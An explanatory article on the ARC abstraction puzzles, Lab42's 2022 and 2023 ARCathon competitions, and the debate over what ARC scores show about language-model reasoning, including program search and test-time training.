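# The influence of Lab42 and the ARCathons on ARC as a measure of AI progress

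## The ARC puzzles, Lab42 and the two ARCathons

Lab42 is a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory in Davos, Switzerland. In 2022 and 2023 it ran two international competitions, the ARCathons, with François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. Contestants wrote programs to solve the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, also called ARC-AGI-1 since 2024), a set of 1,000 small visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. The ARCathons followed a first contest on the data-science platform Kaggle in 2020 and preceded the ARC Prize, a much larger yearly competition that began in 2024. From 2020 to the end of 2023 the best official score rose from about 20% to 30%, while language models kept improving on most other tests. Researchers still disagree about what this slow progress meant, whether the ARCathons contributed to the much faster progress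 that followed, and what the high scores of later models prove.

### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). An unstated rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The puzzle also includes one more input grid (occasionally two or three) without its output. The solver has to infer the rule and build the missing output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids run from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours.

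Swico, a Swiss association of technology companies, printed an easy one for newcomers in September 2022, in Swico's *Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen künstlichen Intelligenz*. Its rule is to fill with yellow whatever green encloses. Here is a miniature version, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

```
Example 1      . G G . .         . G G . .
               G . . G .   -->   G Y Y G .
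               . G G . .         . G G . .
```

Example 2      G G G . .         G G G . .
               G . . . .   -->   G . . . .
               G G G . .         G G G . .

Test           G G G . G G G .
               G . G . G . . .   -->   ?
               G . G . G . . .
               G G G . G G G .
```

A black cell turns yellow when it is inside a closed green shape. In both examples, the second cell of the middle row has green above, below and to the left. It turns yellow in the first example but stays black in the second, where the shape has an opening on the right, so the number of green neighbours does not determine the colour. The black corners in the first example also stay black, so the edge of the grid does not count as a wall. In the test grid, the two cells inside the left-hand shape turn yellow and everything else stays the same.

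Once someone knows the rule, programming it is routine. The code in Swico's article starts outside the shapes, spreads up, down, left and right through black cells, then turns every unreached cell yellow, except the green ones. Finding the rule is the hard part, and each puzzle has a different one.

One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and a puzzle with several test inputs counts as solved only if all the answers are right. A 30 by 30 grid in ten colours allows 10^900 possible answers, so random guessing has almost no chance of success. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, as did the 2020 contest, but later contests allowed only two.

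Chollet put 400 puzzles into a training set and 400 into a public evaluation set, and held back the other 200. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 scored entries on 100 of those 200, the private evaluation set. Contestants never see these puzzles, but submit a program that the organisers run offline.

People do fairly well on the puzzles, though not as well as Lab42 suggested when it told the press that humans solve 85% on average. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles and measured averages of 76% on the training set and 64% on the public evaluation set. For 790 of the puzzles, at least one participant found the solution within three attempts.

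### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet hid the puzzles because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a particular task. Developers can give a system skill, he argues, by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on unlimited data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent by his definition.

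On this view, a fair test uses problems that neither the system nor its developer has seen, and makes its assumptions about prior knowledge explicit. ARC assumes only what Chollet, borrowing from developmental psychology, calls core knowledge. This consists of the ideas that objects persist and touch and that some processes have goals, along with small numbers, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. The puzzles require no knowledge of language or other facts about the world.

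He thought competitions were a good way to drive research, but he also saw that teams optimising a single score find shortcuts. Winning models on Kaggle, he wrote, are often too specialised for the real version of the problem. The first ARC contest soon became an example of this.

The Kaggle Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge of 2020 had 913 teams and a prize pool of $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the name icecuber with a program search, in which the computer tries combinations of small operations until one reproduces all the examples of a puzzle. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how his program works. Wind wrote 142 grid operations by hand, which together form a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one purpose. The program, which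 contains no machine learning, applies these operations to the input grids and then to the results, storing the grids this produces. It then combines the stored grids into the closest match it can find for the example outputs.

Wind's account, reproduced by a 2024 contestant with the pseudonym ironbar (ironbar, in *State of the art*), shows how much of the work was human. He hand-coded solutions to 100 of the public evaluation puzzles to learn which operations the language still lacked. The search went only three or four operations deep. Running it again on copies of each puzzle flipped along the diagonal raised the number of hidden puzzles solved from 17 to 21, a larger gain than came from increasing the search depth from three to four. Wind did not think the solution brought artificial general intelligence any closer. By Chollet's definition he was right, because Wind had done most of the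 skill acquisition himself.

### Lab42 and its target of 42%

Lab42 announced its launch in a press release (Lab42, 2022) from Davos on 25 May 2022, during the World Economic Forum, and opened on 1 July. The Mindfire Foundation runs the lab. Pascal Kaufmann, a technology entrepreneur, founded both, and Rolf Pfister headed the lab's research. *Lab42*, a profile on Academia Raetica's regional science site, puts the staff at seven.

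The press release promised human-level AI through a new generation of algorithms far more capable than existing machine learning. It also promised to carve the names of the most successful contestants in stone in the Swiss Alps. In it, Chollet argued that the models of the time could solve tasks perfectly without showing intelligence, so the field needed new ways to measure progress. ARC was to serve this purpose. Kaufmann told Swico that Lab42 wanted to raise the record, then 29%, to at least 42%.

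He also ruled out deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. He said it had demonstrably failed on ARC, so Lab42 was looking above all for creative people from any discipline. According to Swico's article, it failed because such methods usually need millions of examples and test problems that resemble those in training. Ruling out deep learning was a fair reading of the evidence in 2022, but the second ARCathon undermined that conclusion.

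### The ARCathon of 2022

Entry was free and opened on 1 September 2022. Teams were to have two to five members, as mixed as possible, including at least one who could program. If a team had a promising idea but no programmer, Lab42 offered to supply one. Teams could submit code for testing at any time, and Lab42 published the best results as they came in. Promising algorithms were to become open source. Swico's notice describes a nationwide contest between Swiss companies, schools and other organisations, but 118 teams from 47 countries took part, according to ARC Prize's timeline.

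Lab42 settled the ranking on 19 January 2023. Michael Hodel, a student at ETH Zurich, came first, the Davos software company Mirus second, and a Danish iOS developer third. James Ainooson of Vanderbilt University tied for fourth with another program search, written in his own image-manipulation language. Hodel received his trophy in Davos at the Swiss AI awards, where the main honour went to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. ZHAW's *Global Swiss AI Award presented to Demis Hassabis, CEO of DeepMind* reports an audience of about 50 people from AI, politics and research.

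ARC Prize's timeline gives percentages for the winners of 2020 and 2023 but not for Hodel, who won in 2022. The local report, Davoser Zeitung's *Lab42* (2023), doesn't give his score either, but it suggests that his entry did not beat the previous record of 29% by itself. It says that Lab42 and Hodel pushed the record above 30% together after the contest, by combining existing solvers. If Hodel's entry had already broken the record, a Davos newspaper would probably have reported it.

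It is less certain whether the new entries also scored below Wind's 20% or so. The first ARCathon probably produced no single program better than Wind's, and its one advance in score probably came from combining old programs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote in early 2024 that no single system had passed 20% on the hidden puzzles in three international competitions. That would mean no single system in 2022 beat the 2020 winner, but the claim is weak evidence because it also covers the 2023 contest, where it is wrong.

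### The ARCathon of 2023

The second contest drew more than 265 teams from 65 countries, over twice as many teams as the first. Team SM (Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia) and MindsAI (then just Jack Cole) tied for first place at 30%.

MindsAI used a neural network. Cole and Osman (2025) describe the mature form of the method in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*; an early version won in 2023. They further trained LongT5, a language model of modest size, on ARC-like puzzles, many of them generated by program. The model receives the whole puzzle as one line of text, with digits for colours, and writes out the answer grid directly, without searching through hand-written operations. The solver also works on rotated and mirrored copies of the puzzle, turns its answers back and picks the most frequent one. The most consequential part of the method, a short round of extra training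 on the puzzle it is about to answer, is best discussed with the events of 2024.

Much less is on record about Team SM's solver. ARC Prize's timeline gives the names and the score but not the method. Program search could certainly have come close to 30% by then. In *Iteration 6. Ensemble with 2020 solution*, ironbar reports that a public notebook scored 26 on the leaderboard in 2024 by adding a few specialised solvers to Wind's old program. The report doesn't connect the notebook with Team SM, so the score shows only what the old approach could still achieve.

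The 2023 result was more of an advance than the tie suggests, because at least one of the two winners reached 30% with a single learned system, of the kind Lab42 had dismissed a year earlier. The score itself was well short of Lab42's 42%, and a combination of old search programs had already reached roughly the same level.

### The four competitions and the disputed records

| Competition | Host | Prize money | Teams | Top private score |
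|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle challenge, 2020 | Kaggle, with Chollet | $20,000 | 913 | about 20% (icecuber) |
| ARCathon 2022 | Lab42, with Chollet | $100,000 | 118 | no figure in ARC Prize's timeline (Hodel) |
| ARCathon 2023 | Lab42, with Chollet | $100,000 | over 265 | 30% (Team SM and MindsAI) |
| ARC Prize 2024 | Mike Knoop and Chollet | over $1 million | 1,430 | 53.5% |

The table's prize money for the ARCathons comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, which gives $100,000 for each. That brings the total for the first three contests to $220,000, but Bober-Irizar and Banerjee write only of "over $100,000". The table's 53.5% is the best score among the 2024 prize winners, who had to publish their code. Cole and Osman report 58% for their own system that year.

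The record figures for the earlier years conflict mainly because some are for single programs and others for combinations of programs. For 2020, however, 20%, 20.6% and 21% all describe Wind's winning entry. Wind counted 21 solved puzzles out of 100. The 20.6% used by Bober-Irizar and Banerjee probably comes from counting test grids instead of puzzles. A few puzzles have more than one test grid, and 21 right answers out of 102 would give 20.6%. ARC Prize rounds the score to 20%.

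The figures around 30% that circulated before the end of 2023 are scores for combined programs. The 29% that Lab42 set out to beat was a combined score, according to Davoser Zeitung, and so was the "above 30%" that Lab42 and Hodel reached after the first ARCathon had closed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports about 31% for Wind's program together with the 2020 runner-up, which had scored 19% by itself, and cites a message from Chollet in April 2023 that this was still the record. This may well be the same result as Lab42's, though neither source confirms it. If the combination kept everything that each program could solve, the two programs had only about nine solved puzzles in common, and slightly more than half of the puzzles each one solved were ones the other missed. Both failed on about 69 of the 100 puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V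 On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), which appeared that November, shortly before the second ARCathon ended, still gave 31% as the highest accuracy to date.

The official figure for the end of 2023 is 30%. The conflicting figure of 33% seems to be later. In a comment that ironbar reproduces, Chollet gave 33% as the best score so far on Kaggle's private leaderboard, and the 2024 Kaggle contest did not open until June.

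Small gaps between these scores mean little. With 100 puzzles, each one is worth one percentage point, and if the private set is treated as a random sample of possible ARC puzzles, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100). The change in the number of attempts matters even less. In ironbar's test, the second attempt raised the old search program from 24 to 26, and a third would presumably add less. So 29%, 30%, 31% and 33% are practically the same result. Among single programs, only the step from Wind's 20% to MindsAI's 30% is large enough to need an explanation.

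## Did the flat scores show that language models cannot reason abstractly?

Between 2020 and early 2024, the best ARC score rose only from 20% to 33%. Over the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and language models reached human level on one benchmark after another. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. Critics replied that few people had worked on ARC, that the contest rules kept out the largest models, and that the models had trouble seeing the grids.

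### The stalled-progress argument

Chollet blamed the models' failures on their inability to deal with anything new. In remarks that Greenblatt (2024) quotes and disputes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Chollet said that the puzzles are not complex, need very little knowledge, and can be solved even by children. He argued that ARC is special only because it resists memorisation, so a lack of knowledge could not explain why models that know far more than any person fail. In The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, he said that GPT-4o has memorised millions of patterns and applies them to new inputs, which works well until a problem is really novel.

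Lab42 had made a similar argument in January 2023. According to Davoser Zeitung, it said that ChatGPT worked by statistics "without understanding the content" and that intelligence would need completely new approaches. Its evidence was that ChatGPT gave misleading answers to logical questions and cited publications that don't exist. Inventing a reference is a different failing from being unable to infer a rule, so this evidence did little to support the claim about ARC.

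The contest record mattered more to Knoop. He told The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize* that he had given up running Zapier's product and engineering work in 2022 to study AI, and had noticed that models were catching up with people faster and faster on other benchmarks while progress on ARC was slowing down. He didn't think this was an accident, and it led him to propose a bigger prize. Two of the three contests behind that record were ARCathons. By the autumn of 2024, ARC Prize had turned slow progress in a small competition into a claim about the whole field. Its home page, which listed Lab42 as a co-presenter, opened with the words "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed."

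Knoop's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disagreed. After three years of heavy use, he was convinced that language models were clearly getting better at reasoning, though he also thought their trouble with ARC was important.

The leaderboard was weak evidence about language models because hand-written program searches had set most of its records, and such searches don't improve when OpenAI trains a larger model. Chollet and Knoop had better evidence from direct prompting, in which a tester gives a language model the puzzle as text and scores its answer, with no search or further training.

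### Direct-prompting scores up to 2024

GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles. Several groups tried later models on parts of ARC in 2023, and their best results with plain text were around 10–12%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. In 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize began using a semi-private evaluation set, 100 other unpublished puzzles for models that run on their makers' servers. ARC Prize (2024) lists these results, with one attempt per puzzle:

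| Model | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21% |

These scores strongly support Chollet's side. Nobody had limited the models' size or computing, and GPT-4o still failed on 95 of 100 puzzles. The last two rows already look less flat, however. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o. (OpenAI's o3 followed in December.)

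### ConceptARC

Many ARC puzzles are hard for people too, so a low score doesn't show whether a model lacks the basic concept or fails because the puzzle is complicated. Moskvichev and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute designed ConceptARC to distinguish between these possibilities. They chose 16 concepts, such as counting or inside and outside, and made ten new, easy puzzles for each, with three test inputs per puzzle. A program might solve one counting puzzle by a trick, but it is unlikely to solve ten different ones that way.

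The researchers gave the 480 test inputs to 415 people online, to Wind's 2020 program and to GPT-4, allowing three guesses each. GPT-4 first received a bare prompt. In the follow-up study, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues added instructions and a worked example. The table gives the scores overall and for some of the concepts. Both GPT-4 columns show results from the setting that makes its answers least random.

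| Concept | People | Wind's program | GPT-4, bare prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 91% | 52% | 19% | 33% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 57% | 10% | 30% |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95% | 60% | 23% | 60% |
| Counting | 88% | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Extracting objects | 86% | 43% | 3% | 13% |

With more randomness, the bare prompt scored 25% and the fuller one still 33%.

The gap between GPT-4 and people is far too large for hard puzzles or contest rules to explain. The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 67 of the original 482 participants for failing the simplest puzzles or giving empty explanations, but that can't account for a difference of 58 points. People's mistakes were also often near misses, in which they clearly understood the rule but made a slip in applying it.

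A better prompt alone raised GPT-4's score from 23% to 60% on tasks testing the concept of top and bottom, matching a program built for ARC. The first score therefore reflected the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 performed poorly and very unevenly on these concepts, but that does not show that it could not form them at all.

### Perception

The people in the study saw coloured grids, while GPT-4 received rows of digits. In text, a cell and the one directly above it are a whole row apart, so a shape that is obvious to the eye is split up among other digits. GPT-4 may have failed to recognise the shapes and so never got as far as reasoning about them.

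The follow-up study used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to test whether pictures would help. On the 48 simplest puzzles, people scored 95%, GPT-4 scored 69% from text, and GPT-4V scored at most 25% from pictures. Pictures did not close the gap with people, although some defenders of language models had expected them to.

They did not settle the objection either. GPT-4V could not reliably copy a grid's colours into text, so the researchers asked it only to describe the output in words. If it found the right rule but described the grid wrongly, they counted the answer as a failure. Greenblatt had similar trouble with GPT-4o, which could not extract the cell colours from pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12. He considered vision an especially large weakness, but he also thought a smart person with only the text and enough time could do much better than GPT-4o. Perception probably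 explains part of the gap between the models and people, but nobody had measured how much.

### Effort and computing limits

ARC had few followers before 2024. Its sponsors called it "relatively obscure" in a foreword published by ARC Prize (2025), and Mitchell (2024) writes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that most people in AI barely knew of it. ARC Prize (2024) reported that, with a million dollars on offer, 700 people entered on Kaggle in little more than a day. At least seven well-funded start-ups later changed their plans to work on the puzzles. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, more in a few months than in the previous four years.

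Chollet answered the charge of neglect by saying that large laboratories had tried ARC but kept their results to themselves because they were bad, according to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a written commentary on his launch-day interview. Outsiders can't check unpublished failures, and the laboratories may have tried ARC without spending months on it. The 2020 contest is better evidence against neglect, because it drew 913 teams and scores still reached only about 20%. Neglect is therefore a poor explanation for the low starting point, but a fairly good one for the slow progress in the following years, when the ARCathons attracted far fewer teams.

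The rules were a separate obstacle. In 2024, entries had 12 hours of running time and no internet access. The time limit was specific to that contest, but the ARCathon organisers also ran every entry offline. This excluded GPT-4, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, and sending it the hidden puzzles would have disclosed them. The scores on the hidden puzzles from those years therefore cover only programs that could run on the organisers' machines.

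However, ARC Prize also ran a second leaderboard in 2024, which allowed the largest models and about a thousand times as much computing. Its best entry reached 53.6% on the semi-private set, practically the same as the best offline entry's score on the private set. By then the limits were lowering scores very little. This doesn't show how much they had lowered scores in 2023, before the offline methods had matured, and the entry that first showed what a large model could do broke both of the 2024 rules.

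### Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent about six days in June 2024 getting GPT-4o to solve ARC puzzles by writing programs. His method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and in several text forms, which list the coordinates of each shape and, where the sizes match, the cells that change between input and output. The prompt also contains worked examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand. It runs to about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
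2. The model reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. A computer runs every program on the example inputs and checks the results against the example outputs.
4. If few programs pass, GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising failures actually produced and tries to correct them, with about 3,000 revisions in all.
5. The programs that reproduce all the examples vote on the test grid, and the three most popular answers go in.

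Greenblatt's system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles and 72% of 100 held-out training puzzles, with three guesses per puzzle. With two guesses, it scored 48% and 70%. LeGris and Vong's participants averaged 64% on the full public evaluation set and 76% on the full training set, so the system was closer to ordinary people than the usual comparison with 85% implied.

Greenblatt at first presented his 50% score as a record, compared with 34% for the best earlier system. The 34% came from the private set, which he couldn't enter, and that earlier system had scored at least as well as his on the public puzzles. He said he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known this. His method then scored 43% on the new semi-private set and 42% on the public one, using 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. GPT-4o had probably seen the public puzzles in training, since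 they were online, but a system relying on remembered answers should have done much worse on the unpublished semi-private set.

GPT-4o's score on the same set rose from 5% to 43% without any change to the model. The human preparation, the number of tries and the automatic check were different, and people disagreed about which of these caused the improvement.

Mitchell doubted that the method did any abstraction. She compared it to computer chess, where programs examine enormous numbers of positions, while good human players understand the position and search little. She argued that being better at abstraction reduces the need for search. A commenter at Redwood Research argued that a random program generator would also find the right answer eventually, but that nobody would call it intelligent.

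Greenblatt replied that a few thousand random Python programs would make no progress, and the figures support him. Wind's 142 operations allow about 2.9 million sequences of three, and Python allows far more programs of that size. Yet GPT-4o solved 26% of the public sample with 128 attempts. Another sceptical reader had asked for success with fewer than 500 programs. Greenblatt reported that an improved version scored 36% with about 256, and the reader said this changed their mind only slightly.

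The result still depended heavily on search. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and revision raised the final score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that without revision, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs to reach 50%. He also gave part of the credit to his own work, since he had spent much of his time on the prompts and the text versions of the grids.

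Chollet did not see this as a refutation. He called the method program synthesis, in which a language model narrows the search to the right region of the space of programs and an exact check tests the candidates. He had given a talk on such combinations in Davos that March. Greenblatt objected that if adding a Python interpreter is enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that AI needs hybrids means very little.

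I think the check in step 3 settles the narrower question. The check can only select a program that GPT-4o has written, so for each puzzle solved, the model must have produced a working version of the rule at least once. It did so unreliably, and it could not reliably distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones without running them.

### The puzzles that program search could already solve

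Greenblatt also concluded that GPT-4o must learn something from the examples in its prompt. He assumed that solving half of ARC takes some learning on each puzzle, and that picking from a few thousand programs is too little to count as that learning. The first assumption is weak, because old programs that learned nothing had solved many of the puzzles.

Between them, the teams in the 2020 contest solved 49 of the 100 private puzzles, and ARC Prize says they all used some form of brute-force program search. No single program came near that total, but each author had thought of different grid operations, so together the programs covered more puzzles. The top two programs together solved about 31, and the remaining teams added about 18 more. Nobody could have entered this combination in the contest, since choosing the right answer from hundreds of programs' guesses would have required knowing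 the solutions.

Nearly half the private set could therefore be solved with a short sequence of operations, provided a programmer had included the right ones. ARC Prize concluded that these puzzles reveal little about general intelligence. That weakens Greenblatt's premise, though his puzzles came from a different set and he used a single system. It also weakens the stalled-progress argument. Every record from 2020 to early 2024 was below 49%, so the whole rise from 20% to 33% could have come from solving more of these easy puzzles. Since even a faster rise in that range would not have shown much progress towards general intelligence, the slow rise is poor evidence that there was none.

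### Inability, neglect or the rules

The best explanation for a flat score differs between the two kinds of score. For direct prompting, it is inability, if that means that models up to GPT-4o could seldom find and apply a new rule unaided. The ConceptARC results support this, since the puzzles were easy and no contest restrictions applied. Greenblatt's result rules out the stronger claim that such models could not do this at all.

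ARC Prize itself moved towards the weaker claim. In December 2024 it declared that progress was no longer stalled, and credited systems such as o1, which it described as going beyond pure deep learning. By that account, the stall had affected only language models used on their own, whereas the ARC Prize home page had described a stall in AI as a whole.

The ARCathon scores don't count against large language models, because the contest rules and the neglect of ARC explain too much of them. No contestant could use GPT-4, though MindsAI did use a smaller language model. The two contests do show that a few hundred teams, working offline with the methods of the time, found nothing that solved much more than 30% of the hidden puzzles.

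## Did the ARCathons prepare the jump of 2024?

The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 ARC Prize contest. MindsAI, joint winner of the second ARCathon, scored highest, and its team by then included Michael Hodel, who had won the first. But the 2024 contest had about ten times the prize money of either ARCathon and more than five times as many teams, and its competitors had better language models to start from.

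The leading offline entries all used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the puzzle it is about to answer. Much of the dispute over the ARCathons is about where this technique came from and how much it raised scores.

### Test-time training on one puzzle

A language model normally uses the same weights, the numbers that determine its output, for every puzzle. Test-time training changes the weights for each puzzle. One such puzzle is the green and yellow one discussed earlier, which has a closed shape in one example and an open shape in the other.

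1. The solver holds out one example. The model sees the closed shape with its yellow filling and has to predict the output for the open shape. Then the two examples swap roles. The solver has the true output in both cases, so it can mark the prediction.
2. The solver makes variants of these practice puzzles. It rotates or mirrors all the grids in the same way and exchanges colours throughout, so that blue might fill whatever red encloses. A grid has eight orientations, but both examples look the same when flipped top to bottom, which leaves four. There are 720 ways to assign three of the ten colours. With two choices of held-out example, this gives 2 × 4 × 720 = 5,760 practice puzzles.
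3. The solver trains the model on some of them. For each one it calculates the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct output. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.
4. The retrained model answers the real test grid, and a vote over rotated and mirrored copies picks the two answers to submit. The solver then discards the changed weights and starts the next puzzle with the original ones.

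Cole and Osman think this helps because a model often settles on a wrong reading of a puzzle and then fails to account for whatever contradicts it. In the green and yellow puzzle, a model might infer that a black cell with three green neighbours turns yellow. That rule fits the closed shape but not the open one, so the training in step 3 makes the model less likely to use it.

### How much the extra training adds

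*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of the method matter. The MIT group used a Llama model with one billion parameters, which it had already trained on artificial puzzles. For each test puzzle, the group trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and left the model's own weights unchanged. It tested the method on 80 public evaluation puzzles, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty.

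| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without rotated, mirrored or recoloured variants | 13 |
| Training on single input–output pairs, with no other examples shown | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |

The paper gives 5 and 29 as percentages, but it also describes a loss of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop, which is correct only if 29 is a number of puzzles. The full method therefore solved about 36% of the sample. The group had tuned its settings on these 80 puzzles, so the gain may be somewhat inflated, but it is far too large to come from tuning alone. Removing the variants cuts the full score by more than half.

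Other groups found large effects too. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the system built by the ARChitects, the German team that won the 2024 prize. Guillermo Barbadillo, who writes as ironbar, took second prize and explains his entry in *Solution Summary*. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, a Cornell-led group (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined test-time training with a model that writes Python programs. The table gives each group's score for a model that outputs grids directly.

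| Source | Puzzle set | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Osman | private | 13% | 39% |
| Barbadillo | private | 11% | 33% |
| Franzen and colleagues | public evaluation | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | public evaluation | 18.3% | 47.1% |
| Li and colleagues | public evaluation | 29.1% | 39.3% |

The MIT figure of 47.1% includes the gain from voting over variants, so it overstates the effect of the training alone. On the private set, which matters most for the jump, the method tripled the score in both cases.

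### From MindsAI to the other teams

Cole and Osman's later figures suggest that their 2023 ARCathon entry already used test-time training. Without it, even their fully trained model reached only 13% on the private set, so the entry's score of 30% would be hard to explain. ARC Prize also credits them with the first use of the method on ARC, in 2023.

According to ARC Prize, MindsAI scored 30% in the ARCathon, then 33% and 41%, and finally 55.5% in the 2024 contest. The team was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. Nobody won the grand prize, and the first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Barbadillo and a contestant called alijs followed with 40%, so only two of the 1,430 teams scored higher than that.

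Since MindsAI's code was secret, the ARChitects and Barbadillo had to build their own systems, but the idea of test-time training was already public. Lab42 had published an essay by Cole and Osman on its website in 2023, and later an interview with Cole. Franzen and colleagues cite that interview as the first suggestion of test-time training for ARC. In June 2024, Cole, Osman and Hodel also explained their approach on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in the episode *New "50%" ARC result and current winners interviewed*.

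The clearest evidence comes from Barbadillo, who calls MindsAI the most relevant prior work. He says the team's interviews contained little information, but enough for him to make educated guesses and replicate the results. He describes his own entry as an extension of theirs. His system uses MindsAI's method of voting over rotated copies and adds Wind's 2020 program, which ran on the processor while the neural network used the graphics card.

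It is less clear whether the MIT group built on Cole and Osman's work. Cole and Osman say that it drew on their 2023 essay and the podcast, but the conference version of the MIT paper cites neither and traces the idea to older work outside ARC. *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) credits the MIT system with introducing test-time training to ARC. If the ARCathon entry used the method, that credit is wrong, because the MIT paper appeared about a year later, in November 2024. The MIT group may still have arrived at the method independently.

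### Hodel's puzzle generators

Test-time training works best on a model that has already been trained on many similar puzzles. Cole and Osman trained a mid-sized model on all their data and a larger one on about a tenth of it. The larger model did better before test-time training, but afterwards it scored 26% and the mid-sized one 39%. The public training set was far too small for this kind of preparation, so teams needed more data.

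Hodel provided some of it. In 2023 he released a domain-specific language for ARC and programs written in it that solve the original training puzzles. He then wrote a generator for each of the 400 puzzles, a collection known as RE-ARC, which he describes in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024). Each generator picks the grid size, the colours and the number of objects at random, within the limits of the puzzle's rule, and builds an input and an output. A second program, the verifier, independently computes the output from the input, and Hodel keeps only the pairs on which the two programs agree. The verifiers consist entirely of operations from his 2023 language, and many build directly on his earlier solutions.

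Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples. For a typical puzzle, the code makes about 1,000 verified examples per second. These examples follow the 400 known rules and add no new ones, which is why Franzen and colleagues used no other extra dataset in their 2025 paper. They worried that other collections might contain puzzles much like those in the evaluation set, which would make the test easier than Chollet intended.

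At least four of the leading groups of 2024 trained on RE-ARC:

- MindsAI, which found that it improved performance but gives no figure.
- The ARChitects. Li and colleagues say that the team also benefited from their own data, so the contest entry probably used more than the 2025 paper describes.
- Barbadillo, for whom it supplied 400 of 1,420 puzzles.
- Li and colleagues, who added 100,000 RE-ARC examples to the training of their grid-predicting model.

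None of them reports what happens when RE-ARC alone is removed, so its share of the jump is unknown. More data did not always help. Barbadillo saw no significant improvement when he added the large collection of puzzles that Li's group had generated with language models. He suspected that these puzzles contained too little that was new.

All this practice is hard to reconcile with Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 artificial puzzles is cheating, and answer that their real data is 160 programs written by hand, from which everything else is computed. That is a fair defence of their data efficiency, but the programs contain a good deal of human knowledge about ARC, much as Wind's 142 operations did. Unlike Wind's system, a test-time-trained model learns something from each new puzzle, and the gains in the tables come from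 that step. Barbadillo thought the approach might eventually solve ARC with enough artificial data, but that doing so would teach researchers little about general intelligence.

### The handover from Lab42 to ARC Prize

In its closing announcement of 2024, ARC Prize thanked three members of Lab42, Rolf Pfister, Oliver Schmid and Hansueli Jud, for helping the ARC community through the transition. The official citation for the 2024 Kaggle contest also lists Jud among its organisers.

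ARC Prize also thanked former ARCathon participants Hodel, Cole, Osman and Simon Ouellette, whose earlier work had brought newcomers up to speed quickly. MindsAI used a program for generating practice puzzles that Ouellette had written in 2023. Ouellette also won a runner-up award for a paper in the 2024 contest.

Lab42 and Chollet had also collected puzzles from the public for a successor to ARC, which they called ARC 2. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. ARC Prize says that the Lab42 team contributed significantly to advancing it, but doesn't say in its announcement how many of the collected puzzles it includes. Lab42's part could be anything from a few ideas to a large share of the puzzles.

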